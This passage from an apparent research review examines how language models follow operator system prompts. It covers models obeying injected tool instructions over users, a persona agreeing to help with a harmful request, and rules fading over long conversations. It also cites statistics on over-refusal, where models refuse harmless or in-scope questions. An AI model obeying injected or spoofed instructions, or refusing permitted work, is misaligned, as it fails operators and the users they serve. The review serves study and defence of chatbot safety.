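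Evidence from activations supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible requirements. Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts, yet its activations contained a readable signal about how to resolve them. That researchers can read such a signal does not prove that the model uses it when writing a reply.

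The first version of a 2026 paper by Leong reported that models flagged a false claim of authority in 98.7% of trials and acted on it in 99.3%. The second version, *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), withdraws the interpretation that the models recognised the claim as false. The automatic flag had mostly matched negated phrases, and two blind judges who reviewed 150 repeated responses never agreed that the model had recognised the claim as false.

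### How recent models compare

The models in *Control Illusion* date from 2024, and those in WhoWins are all open-weight. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested a wider range, with 32 configurations of commercial and open-weight models, and ran every scenario five times. In one group of scenarios, the user's request conflicts with the system prompt, and in the other, text returned by a tool conflicts with the user's request. The table gives the share of scenarios in which selected models followed the higher-ranking instruction.

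| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these results are no longer the best available. But they show that the best models now follow the system prompt far more reliably than the 2024 models in *Control Illusion* did. They also show that a model can handle direct requests from users well and still follow instructions hidden in a web page or an email, as Grok did.

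These scores are not directly comparable with those from WhoWins. McCauley and colleagues count a refusal as a success when the rule is a prohibition, whereas in WhoWins the model usually has to choose one of several positive instructions. The largest Qwen 3 model's 60.4% is therefore compatible with the much lower WhoWins scores of smaller Qwen models.

The type of rule also matters. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the average score was 93.8% for rules about permitted topics and opinions, 82.0% for rules against disclosing information, and 53.2% for a ban on using any tools. The pharmacy's rule to keep to pharmacy matters is therefore one of the easier kinds to follow. Indirect requests, where an ordinary task happens to require breaking the rule, succeeded slightly more often than direct ones. Stricter wording of the rule raised some scores and lowered others.

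### From formatting rules to safety rules

Most of these experiments avoid harmful requests on purpose. Code can check whether a reply is in French, and a conflict over language measures whether the model follows the higher-ranked instruction without also measuring its training to refuse dangerous requests. Geng and colleagues did not test safety rules. The refusal tasks in WhoWins only test whether the model will run a harmless action, and McCauley and colleagues used mostly benign requests with a single user message.

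The best evidence that the results carry over comes from IH-Challenge. Its training tasks used words like "kiwi" and secret PINs, and left out jailbreaks because a short program cannot grade them reliably. Guo and colleagues still tested the trained model on difficult safety-sensitive conversations, with a written safety policy in the system prompt. The training cut unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% and left the model about as helpful. Guo and colleagues suggest that the training helped because an unsafe request also conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction.

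The failure rates themselves carry over less well from formatting to disclosure. In the scenarios with tools, the models in McCauley and colleagues' benchmark resisted changes to the format of the reply only 49.8% of the time, but resisted attempts to extract or send out information 80.3% of the time. Their formatting failures alone would have overstated how dangerous they were. For conflicts between the user and the system prompt, the order was reversed, with 84.5% for formatting and 82.0% for disclosure, so no fixed adjustment converts one kind of score into the other.

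A harmful request has to get past the model's trained refusal as well as the operator's rule, so safety rules should fail less often than formatting rules. But people who want a forbidden answer may try many times and learn from each refusal, as the paid attackers did, and a benchmark with one fixed request doesn't measure that. "Safety" can also have a narrow meaning in these studies. In Kariyappa and Suh's experiment, it means protecting a secret or access to a system, which is different from withholding medical advice.

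Training supports some of the pharmacy's rules more than others. Without the system prompt, the model may still refuse a request for a dangerous amount of a drug. It probably wouldn't refuse an ordinary question about ibuprofen, which a general-purpose assistant can reasonably answer, and it certainly shouldn't refuse a request for a job letter. For those last two requests, the pharmacy depends almost entirely on the model ranking the pharmacy's instruction above the customer's.

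## How rules and personas fade as a conversation grows

The pharmacy's chatbot may follow its dosing rule when a conflict arises in the first exchange, then break the rule when the same conflict arises fifty messages later. The rule is still in the input, unchanged, but the text around it has grown from a few hundred tokens to many thousands. Lu and colleagues found that a conversation's topic also shifts a chatbot's persona, so researchers have to separate the effect of length from the effect of topic.

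### The prompt's share of attention

The attention weights that a model gives to earlier tokens add up to 1, so every new token competes with the old ones for a fixed total. In the simplest case, uniform attention, all tokens get equal weight. A prompt of P tokens followed by t others then has a share of

P / (P + t)

If the pharmacy's system prompt is 500 tokens long, it makes up 33% of the context (500/1,500) when the conversation reaches 1,000 tokens and 2.4% (500/20,500) when it reaches 20,000. The share of a 20-token dosing rule within that prompt falls from 1.3% to 0.1%. Researchers call this decline "dilution."

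The 2.4% is a point of comparison, not an estimate of how much influence the rule has left, because real attention is not uniform. A trained model gives more weight to tokens relevant to what it is computing, so when a user asks about ibuprofen, it can still use a distant rule about doses. Models also favour recent text in some layers, and they often put a lot of weight on the first token, whatever it is. The prompt can also act indirectly, because later tokens take in some of its information and pass it on to the tokens after them.

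### How fast a prompt fades inside a model

Xiang measured this fading directly in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (October 2026) by running a model on two different prompts, following each with the same human-written text, and comparing the activations at matching points in that text. Since the text was identical, any remaining difference had to come from the prompts.

The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models. If α is 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter when t grows tenfold. If α were 1, as uniform attention to the prompt alone would eventually produce, it would fall to a tenth. In untrained models, the difference shrank more slowly, with α at about 0.2 to 0.5, because later tokens kept passing the prompt's information along, an effect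 that training weakened early on.

The traces of two unrelated sentences faded at about the same rate as those of two sentences that differed by one word (decay exponents of 0.70 and 0.69 in a late layer of one trained model). A more distinctive prompt left a larger trace at every point, but that trace did not fade more slowly.

Xiang then tested whether dilution was the cause by adding a bonus to the prompt's attention scores that grew with the length of the text. In a late layer of the same model, this cut the exponent from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong bonus for a passage just after the prompt cut it only to 0.53. The prompt bonus also made the model 16% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity.

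A half-strength bonus to the model's attention on the instruction had smaller drawbacks and still visibly changed behaviour. When Xiang told a small Qwen chat model to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens, the bonus raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. On a larger version, a constant bonus worked as well as one that had the same average strength but grew with the length of the text.

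### A theorem about very long texts

Xiang also proved a limit on how slowly a prompt can fade. The proof covers most current chatbot architectures, provided that attention scores stay within fixed bounds and activations do not shrink to almost nothing before the model rescales them. For a model with L layers, the difference between two prompts eventually shrinks at least as fast as

P × (log t)^(L−1) / t

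After enough identical text, the next token hardly depends on which prompt came first.

The theorem may require an extremely long text before it limits the prompt's share of attention. An attention weight is proportional to e raised to the token's score, so if scores differ by as much as Δ, one token can get e^Δ times the weight of another. The proof therefore guarantees only that the prompt's share is at most P × e^Δ / (P + t), where P is the number of tokens in the prompt and t is the number after it. In the early layers of a trained 160-million-parameter model, Δ was typically 17 to 18, which makes e^Δ at least 24 million. For a 500-token prompt, this upper limit would drop below 100% only after about 12 billion tokens. Xiang's longest texts had about 2,000, and at that length the theorem neither predicts the measured exponents nor conflicts with them.

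The largest model measured had 1.5 billion parameters, and in the Qwen models the fading slowed towards the end of the longest texts, so the curve can't be reliably extended to 20,000 tokens. A small difference in activations might also determine whether a chatbot gives a dose.

In a real conversation, the later text also differs, because a chatbot with a rule writes different replies from one without it, and those replies stay in the input. Xiang let models write freely after different prompts and trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from the resulting text. After 512 tokens, the classifier was still 81% to 84% accurate when the prompts were in different languages, but it could not distinguish prompts that differed in details, wording or genre. A rule that shapes every reply, such as one about language, keeps leaving evidence in the text, but the pharmacy's dosing rule leaves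 none until somebody asks about a dose.

### Prohibitions and requirements

This difference may explain a result from Gamage's April 2026 paper, *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*. Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models from eight providers. In each trial, an AI agent investigated a fault in a simulated web application under eight rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. The user asked for a detailed report on the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and code checked the report against every rule.

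In some trials, Gamage also gave the agent descriptions of 20 irrelevant cloud-computing tools, which added about 10,000 tokens to the input. The table shows how often Mistral Large 3 followed two of the rules. Each figure is based on 30 conversations.

| Turn | No bullet points | No bullet points, with extra tools | Incident number, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 53% | 53% | 100% |
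| 13 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| 16 | 33% | 43% | 100% |
| 20 | 27% | 33% | 100% |
| 25 | 20% | 20% | 100% |

Without the extra tools, the agent's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. It always included the incident number, and its use of the other two required phrases stayed at 93% or above. An operator who monitored only the required phrases would have missed the decline. No user had tried to manipulate the agent; between the opening requests and the report, the scripted user messages only told it to continue.

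Gamage attributes the gap to dilution. A required phrase can survive because it appears in the model's recent replies, whereas only the original rule counteracts the model's habits when something is prohibited. A simpler explanation is that the model just copies its earlier replies, including the required incident number and, after the first lapse, the prohibited bullet points. Gamage did not measure attention and acknowledges that the study's design cannot fully separate the two explanations.

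### How far the result extends

The rules concerned formatting, so safety training did not reinforce them. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never reveal credentials", but did not test rules of the second kind. Not all of the formatting prohibitions faded. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks fell from 100% to 53%, but it followed the bans on the word "however" and on the first person at least 90% of the time at every depth. The rules that faded opposed strong habits, since models tend to use bullet points and code blocks in long technical reports. The pharmacy's dosing rule may also oppose a strong habit, because a general-purpose assistant ordinarily answers dosing questions.

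The paper describes the rules as part of the system prompt, but the agent read them in a file at turn 2, after the user told it to. Text that arrives through a tool has the lowest rank in the instruction hierarchy, so a model might follow a rule more reliably if it were actually in the system prompt.

In a regression on 4,004 trials, the number of tokens predicted failure (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸), and the number of turns had no detectable effect beyond that (p = 0.78). This would mean that ten long messages are riskier than twenty short ones.

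The amount of extra text alone does not easily explain other results from the same experiment. The 10,000 extra tokens lowered Mistral's compliance at turn 5 but made no consistent difference afterwards. Gamage also gave two other models neutral tool descriptions that were slightly longer than the cloud-computing ones. If dilution were the only cause, these should have done at least as much harm. They accounted for only 38% of the added failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B, so the subject of the extra text evidently matters too.

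The contrast between the two kinds of rule was also much less regular outside Mistral. Gamage kept separate records for each rule in only four of the 12 models:

- Qwen 3.5 followed the ban on bullet points 60% of the time at turn 5 and 10% at turn 25. It always included two of the required phrases but produced the third in fewer than half of its reports.
- Nemotron 120B followed the ban less often after turn 5, but without a steady decline, and it became better at including the required phrases.
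- Gemma 4 31B broke the ban twice in 363 trials and made almost no other errors.

Gemma's inputs grew just as the other models' did, but it still kept to the rule over 25 turns. Gamage could not establish why.

### Characters that fade back to the assistant

When a rule fades, the model falls back on its trained habits, which include refusing dangerous requests. *Persistent Personas* followed this process over more than 100 rounds of conversation. The researchers used system messages to assign eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others were everyday requests, such as a recipe for shortbread. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and added test questions there, so they could ask a model the same question after no rounds, after a dozen and after the whole dialogue.

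The characters faded towards the default assistant in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user asked for practical help. The longest dialogues were between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, within every model's limit, so the description of the character was still in the input. By the end, a text-mining tool found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the default model's. Larger models kept their characters better, but their characters also faded.

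As the characters faded, the models refused more unsafe requests, and in the interviews they also refused more harmless ones. Gemma 3 27B, playing a character called Mary Sibley, at first agreed to explain how to stage a massacre for a television show, but refused after 102 rounds.

This can be reconciled with Gamage's result, where length made a model less obedient, if a reply depends on trained habits, the operator's text and the recent conversation. Trained habits are in the model's weights rather than the input, so added text does not dilute them. As the operator's text loses influence, the model moves towards how it would behave without that text, unless the recent conversation steers it elsewhere.

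Whether this fading makes a chatbot safer depends on how the operator's text affected refusals. A description of a vampire persona weakens trained refusal, so refusal recovers as the description fades. The pharmacy's dosing rule tells the chatbot to refuse requests it wasn't trained to refuse, so it becomes more likely to answer them as the rule fades. Over the same long conversation, a chatbot could therefore become stricter about one request and laxer about another. This is an inference from two separate experiments, neither of which tested a written ban and a trained refusal together.

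It also assumes a fairly neutral conversation. The interview questions and recipes in *Persistent Personas* did little to push a model towards harm. When OpenAI warned that safety training may degrade in long conversations, it was discussing people in acute distress. Their messages can pull a chatbot away from its assistant persona while the operator's text is losing influence.

### Sarcasm and coldness over 100 turns

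In a larger study from June 2026, *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian tested whether a chatbot's manner also returns to its default. They wrote system prompts for a sarcastic adviser and a cold, machine-like one, and compared both with the model's default style. They replayed 100 scripts of 100 user messages each, on entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health, with three models in all three styles, producing 90,000 replies. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 7 on qualities such as harm, inappropriate communication and empathic language.

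The system prompts worked well at first, but over the 100 turns the replies moved back towards each model's default, some much further than others. The table shows the average distance from the default on the relevant scales, early and late in the conversation.

| Model | Sarcastic style | Cold style |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
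| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini lost about 60% of their sarcasm, while Gemini kept nearly all of it. The cold style lasted better than sarcasm in DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, and all three models kept more than 70% of it. Both styles faded about twice as fast in finance, medicine and mental health, taken together, as in entertainment. This is relevant to a pharmacy, whose customers mostly write about their health.

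Reani and colleagues interpret the fading of the cold style as control by the companies that train the models. In their view, users who want an unemotional chatbot cannot reliably keep one. The scores fit that reading, but they also fit a system prompt that loses influence. Their term, "affective default lock-in", is strong for a cold style that mostly survived 100 turns.

Two features of the method make the rate of fading uncertain. The software used a sliding window to manage long conversations, which limits how much earlier text the model receives. The model may therefore have received little more text at turn 90 than at turn 50, and the early replies, where the style was strongest, may no longer have been included. The judge also received three human-rated examples with each reply, matched to its style, subject and stage of the conversation. If the examples for late turns had lower ratings,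 they could have lowered the late scores, but this can't explain the whole result, because Gemini's sarcasm scores barely changed under the same procedure.

A lasting persona is not necessarily safe. In a separate single-message test, Gemini also played a deliberately harmful adviser in all 100 attempts. GPT-4o mini refused or overrode the role every time, and DeepSeek's service blocked the message or returned an error.

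### Whether drift levels off

If fading always continued, every long conversation would eventually leave the operator's text with no effect. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level instead. They compared the probabilities that a test model gave to possible next tokens with those from GPT-4.1, which they treated as a model that stays on task. Their measure of drift, D, is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical. They describe its course from one turn to the next as

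Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is a systematic tendency that depends on the current level of drift, η is random variation and δ is the effect of any reminder. If g lowers drift when it is high and raises it when it is low, drift fluctuates around an equilibrium.

The researchers estimated this equilibrium by fitting a straight line, a + bD, to the change in drift at each turn. The predicted change is zero when D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which puts the equilibrium at 20.4. Reminders lowered it to 17.6. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimate rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper reports a consistent downward shift.

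The slope b would be negative even if no force restored the model to its equilibrium, though Dongre and colleagues treat its negative values as evidence of such a force. If D varied at random around a fixed level, an unusually high value would tend to be followed by a lower one, and the fitted slope would be about −1. The slopes for the 70B model were −1.05 and −1.01.

The conversations in that task also lasted only eight turns. Drift did not grow over those turns, but that is weak evidence about turn 50. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a persona was still fading when the conversations ended at turn 28. *Persistent Personas* suggests a different kind of limit, since a character that has faded into the default assistant cannot fade any further. A stable level of drift is useful to an operator only if the rule still works at that level.

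### How reminders work

A reminder puts the operator's rule, or a pointer to it, near the end of the input, but adds little to the rule's share of attention. If the pharmacy repeats its 500-token system prompt after 20,000 tokens of conversation, the two copies make up 1,000 of 21,000 tokens, or 4.8% instead of 2.4%. A one-line reminder changes the share even less. Most of the benefit presumably comes from making the rule relevant to the reply the model is about to write and from the reminder's position, because models often favour later instructions over earlier ones.

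Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played a student with symptoms of ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated the strength of the symptoms from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 by the end of the conversation.

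The researchers varied the content of the reminders. One version repeated the full description of the student, and another told the model in two sentences to remember its persona. In a third, a separate monitoring model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a specific correction. They sent the first two either on a fixed schedule or only when the ratings had moved by more than about 4 points. The percentages measure how much each kind slowed the decline after reminders began, compared with no reminders.

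| Content | Fixed schedule | Only after drift |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 22% | 27% |
| Full description | 35% | 38% |
| Specific correction | not tested | 87% |

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule (p = 0.77), and it took no fewer reminders. By the time the ratings crossed the threshold, the persona had already slipped. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. The full description worked somewhat better than the short reminder, and the specific correction worked far better than either, but even that did not stop the decline.

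The 87% figure is probably too high. The monitoring model based its corrections on the same 18 symptom ratings that the researchers used for scoring, so the corrections may have helped the student do well on that questionnaire rather than stay in character generally. They were also based on more information about the recent conversation than the other reminders were.

The effect of a reminder was short-lived. On the fixed schedule, ratings fell by about 5 points on average between checkpoints when there was no reminder and hardly changed when there was one. The intervals without a reminder include the steep fall at the start, which exaggerates the contrast. The software deleted each reminder after a single reply, so the effect might last longer if the reminder stayed in the conversation.

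These results concern a character, and it is less clear whether reminders help a model keep following a ban. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before compliance drops below 50%, which would mean at least every 10 turns for Mistral and every 7 for Qwen. Gamage states that this restores compliance, but none of the trials included a repeated rule. The 7-turn interval would also have been too long for the agents with extra tools, which followed the ban on bullet points only 10% of the time at turn 5. In the small pilot by Liu and colleagues, regular interventions did no better than a single instruction at the start.

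### Reminders against a determined user

Most of this evidence comes from cooperative conversations. The friend in Leins and colleagues' experiment was an attentive listener who asked short, kind questions, and Gamage's user only wanted the fault investigated. Dongre and colleagues came closest to testing an adversarial user. In their eight-turn task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone, then a personal anecdote, then bigger departures from the rules. The model received reminders at turns 3 and 6. But the user's requests were scripted, so the user could not react to a reminder or try another approach after a refusal.

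Leins and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Xie and colleagues in which self-reminders made ChatGPT less susceptible to jailbreaks. Reminders may therefore offer some benefit under attack, but resisting a jailbreak is a different task from following a rule throughout a long conversation. A reminder is also still a soft rule, so a customer who wants a dose can argue against it as she did against the original.

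How an operator sends the reminder matters more with such a customer. Leins and colleagues put theirs in a user message that began with "System:". This was harmless in a simulation, where nobody else would use that prefix. In a deployed chatbot, a customer could type it too, so the pharmacy would need to send its reminders in a real system or developer message, if the model's chat template accepts one at that point.

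## What safety wording in a system prompt changes

When a chatbot breaks its rules, the operator will often try to improve their wording. Suppose the pharmacy rewrites its ban on dosing advice, and the chatbot then refuses 90% of requests for a dose, up from 74%. The chatbot may have become better at recognising these requests, or it may have become more cautious about everything, and so also refuse more customers who only want to know what a leaflet says. The refusal rate for forbidden requests would be 90% in either case, so the pharmacy also has to count the harmless questions that the chatbot refuses.

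### Measuring judgement and caution separately

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates these two changes. It treats an unsafe request as a signal and a refusal as a report that the signal is present. The hit rate, H, is the share of unsafe requests refused, and the false alarm rate (or false positive rate), F, is the share of safe requests refused.

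The standard version assumes every request produces an internal score for how unsafe it seems, and the chatbot refuses when the score passes a cutoff. Scores for safe requests form one bell curve, and scores for unsafe requests form another of the same width, higher on the scale. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

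d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d' means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

Suppose that before the rewrite, the pharmacy chatbot refuses 5% of harmless questions (z = −1.645) and 74% of requests for a dose (z = 0.643). Then d' is 2.3 and c is 0.50. After the rewrite, it refuses 15% of harmless questions (z = −1.036) and 90% of requests for a dose (z = 1.282). This lowers c to −0.12 but leaves d' at 2.3. The new wording has lowered the cutoff for refusing without making the chatbot better at telling dose requests from harmless questions. If refusals of dose requests had risen to 90% while false refusals stayed at 5%, d' would have risen to 2.9.

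With 5,000 harmless questions and 100 requests for a dose each day, the rewrite prevents 16 more forbidden answers but causes 500 more refusals of harmless questions. The pharmacy might accept that if a wrong dose is dangerous and a customer who is needlessly refused only has to make a phone call. An operator makes the same kind of tradeoff when it changes a classifier's threshold.

### Eight kinds of prompt

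*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used these measures to compare 72 system prompts from eight families. Each family had a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. Vague prompts named only a general priority, explicit ones gave conditions for applying it, and the clearest also told the model what to do in uncertain cases.

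Ten open-weight models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered only 28 to 30 requests because of cost. The table gives partial eta squared, which is the variation a factor accounts for as a share of that variation plus the unexplained variation. A value of 0.286 means a share of 28.6%.

| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
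|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt prioritized refusing over answering. On average, c was 0.302 with prompts that prioritized refusing and 0.553 with prompts that prioritized answering. At the average d' of about 2.4, this corresponds to refusing 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones in the first case, and 74% and 4% in the second. Clearer prompts also lowered c, from 0.506 to 0.363, but d' barely changed (2.36 for the vague prompts and 2.41 for the clearest).

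The choice of model mattered far more for both measures. Among the models that answered all 850 requests, d' ranged from 0.98 for a DeepSeek model to 3.02 for Gemma 4 31B. If both refused 5% of safe requests, the DeepSeek model would refuse about 25% of unsafe ones and Gemma about 92%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also found large differences between models. Across 21 of them, the rate of refusing harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

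The effect of prompt family on d' was small but could still matter. Prompts that prioritized answering had an average d' of 2.46, against 2.25 for those that prioritized evidence. With false refusals at 5%, chatbots would refuse 79% of unsafe requests at the higher d' and 73% at the lower. The direction of such differences varied between models, so an operator can't assume that the same wording will help its chatbot. Scoring may explain part of the gap, because Gupta and Tanwisuth counted a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, and the evidence prompts encouraged such questions.

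### What the comparison leaves open

The clearer prompts differed from the vague ones in content as well as clarity. In the family that gave priority to answering, the clearest prompts included an instruction to refuse harmful requests, while the vague ones did not mention refusal. Most other families had a similar difference. The lower criterion may therefore come from adding an instruction to refuse rather than stating a priority more precisely.

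The main analysis also left out the condition with no system prompt, so it shows how one instruction differs from another but not what happens when an operator adds safety wording for the first time.

The figures for the three commercial models are much less certain than the rest. One check gave all 13 models the same 28 requests, of which only eight were unsafe. Each condition used three wordings, so a model's hit rate depended on 24 replies. Missing one unsafe request instead of refusing all 24 would lower a model's d' by about 0.5, more than twice the gap between the answering and evidence prompts. The overall pattern held in this check and among the ten open-weight models alone, but it would be unwise to rank the commercial models by their d'.

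Each test also consisted of a system prompt and a single user message. A rule that works well in that setting can still lose its effect over fifty messages or fail against a persistent customer, and these tests measured neither.

### Other tests that count both errors

In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote a long system prompt for responding to people in crisis or at risk of violence. It instructs the model to refuse warmly, offer a practical step to calm the situation, refer the person to a relevant service and end on a hopeful note. They tested it on Qwen 3.5 27B with 250 safe requests that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording.

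The new prompt raised refusal of the unsafe requests from 63.0% with a generic one-line prompt to 78.5%, and of the safe ones from 12.4% to 24.0%. Barmina and colleagues do not report d' or c, but these rates give a d' of 1.49 with the generic prompt and 1.50 with the new one, while c falls from 0.41 to −0.04. This is almost exactly the pattern in the pharmacy example. Refusal of safe requests rose even though the new prompt told the model to treat educational questions as ordinary ones.

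Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) looked for the same distinction inside the model in an older experiment, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They gave eight small chat models 100 harmful questions and 100 harmless ones with matching verbs, such as how to dispose of evidence and how to dispose of recycling. The models' activations already separated the two groups without a safety prompt. Adding one did not make the separation noticeably clearer, but it tended to move the activations for both groups in the direction that makes refusal more likely.

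The effect of a safety prompt depended on how much safety training a model had already received. Llama 2 never answered the harmful questions even without a safety prompt, so adding Meta's safety prompt only increased false refusals, from 4% to 21% of the harmless questions. A version of OpenChat 3.5 with little safety training answered 58% of the harmful questions without the same prompt and 3% with it, while its false refusals rose only from 0% to 1%.

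OpenChat's result looks like better judgement, and for an operator it was a large gain with almost no measured downside. But the harmless questions were easy, such as how to build a sturdy bridge. A model can become much more cautious before it refuses questions like that, so the test could not reveal most of the downside.

Input with no safety content can also change how readily a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to written requests that never mentioned an image. They tested 22 configurations of 17 models, running some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The image clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 configurations, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. With the image, one small Qwen model refused 74.1% of harmless requests, up from 40.0%.

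As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the image with neutral filler text. The filler usually had less effect than the image, but in Gemma 3 12B it shifted the criterion by 0.87, over three times the average difference between Gupta and Tanwisuth's refusing and answering prompts. The filler was a passage repeated 37 times, so it was probably longer than most system prompts. Even so, a long safety prompt should probably be compared with a neutral one of equal length. Barmina and colleagues compared their safety prompt with a single sentence, so its length, rather than its advice, may have caused some of the extra refusals.

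### A safety persona and 79 jailbreaks

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B a "Safety Monitor" persona, which describes a risk specialist who refuses harmful requests but avoids refusing harmless ones. This safety wording raised the model's refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a collection of jailbreak attempts, from 53.2% to 70.9%.

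The test used 79 attempts, so the persona led to 14 more refusals. Qwen judged whether its own replies were refusals. The safety tests included no harmless requests, so nobody can calculate d' from them. If the persona only made the model more cautious, the same shift would raise a false refusal rate of 5% to about 12%. If false refusals stayed at 5%, d' would have risen by 0.47. The published results fit both possibilities and anything in between.

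Personas can also make a model less accurate. In the same study, expert personas lowered Qwen's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 71.6% to 68.0% in their shortest form and to 66.3% in their longest. The longer Safety Monitor description produced the most refusals, so an operator who wants more refusals might have to accept lower accuracy as well as more false refusals.

### Teaching a chatbot its scope

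Training has already taught most models to recognise common kinds of harm, so a system prompt may add little there. But training does not cover local rules such as the pharmacy's dosing rule, so without the system prompt the chatbot's d' for that rule would be about 0. If the written rule makes the chatbot refuse dosing questions and answer the others, the wording has improved its ability to tell the two apart.

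*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested rules of this kind with 21 specialised chatbots, including a bank assistant and a medical scheduler. Each system prompt described the chatbot's role, the topics it should accept and refuse, and a standard reply for questions outside its scope. The researchers asked relevant questions, plainly unrelated factual questions, and unrelated questions that another model had rewritten to look relevant.

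Llama 3.3 70B refused 69.7% of the plainly unrelated questions and 0.4% of the relevant ones, so the scope set in the system prompt affected its replies. But it refused only 4.2% of the disguised questions. Lei and colleagues then added a reminder after the user's message that told the model to disregard the text above and focus on the system prompt.

They report that this raised Llama's combined score by 41 points. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of relevant questions accepted and the average share of unrelated questions refused. The two rates are more informative separately, so the table shows them before and after the reminder for questions in English, along with d', which is calculated from them.

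| Model | Relevant questions refused | Disguised questions refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% → 1.7% | 4.2% → 85.4% | 0.9 → 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 15.4% → 13.8% | 24.0% → 96.8% | 0.3 → 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% → 1.8% | 63.4% → 73.4% | 2.7 → 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% → 43.4% | 37.3% → 93.8% | 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% → 62.9% | 18.2% → 69.3% | −0.3 → 0.2 |

With the reminder, Llama and Qwen became much better at telling the questions they were there to answer from unrelated ones. GPT-5 improved less, and its gain could come entirely from extra caution. Gemini Flash-Lite began refusing over 40% of the questions it was there to answer, and Gemma refused most of them. An operator who tested only unrelated questions would have concluded that the reminder worked in all five models.

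The reminder only directed the model back to the system prompt, without adding a rule or stating the old one more clearly. The gains for Llama and Qwen are therefore evidence for reminding a model of a rule at the right moment, but little evidence about how to word the rule. Some models needed no reminder. With the ordinary system prompt, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, accepted 99.8% of relevant questions and refused 95.2% of disguised ones.

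Lei and colleagues also ran a two-message test with an HR chatbot. After Llama had answered one disguised question, its refusal rate fell from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised questions and from 99.6% to 53.0% for plainly unrelated ones. This supports the idea that one broken rule acts as a precedent for the next reply. It also shows how much a single-message test can overstate the effect of a written scope in conversation.

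### Prompting instead of safety training

A student experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety tested whether a good system prompt could replace safety training. The system prompts contained a short general instruction, a list of eight principles, thirty lines of rules, or some combination of these. The experiment compared an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had little safety training and used these prompts with RealSafe, a DeepSeek model of the same size with extra safety training.

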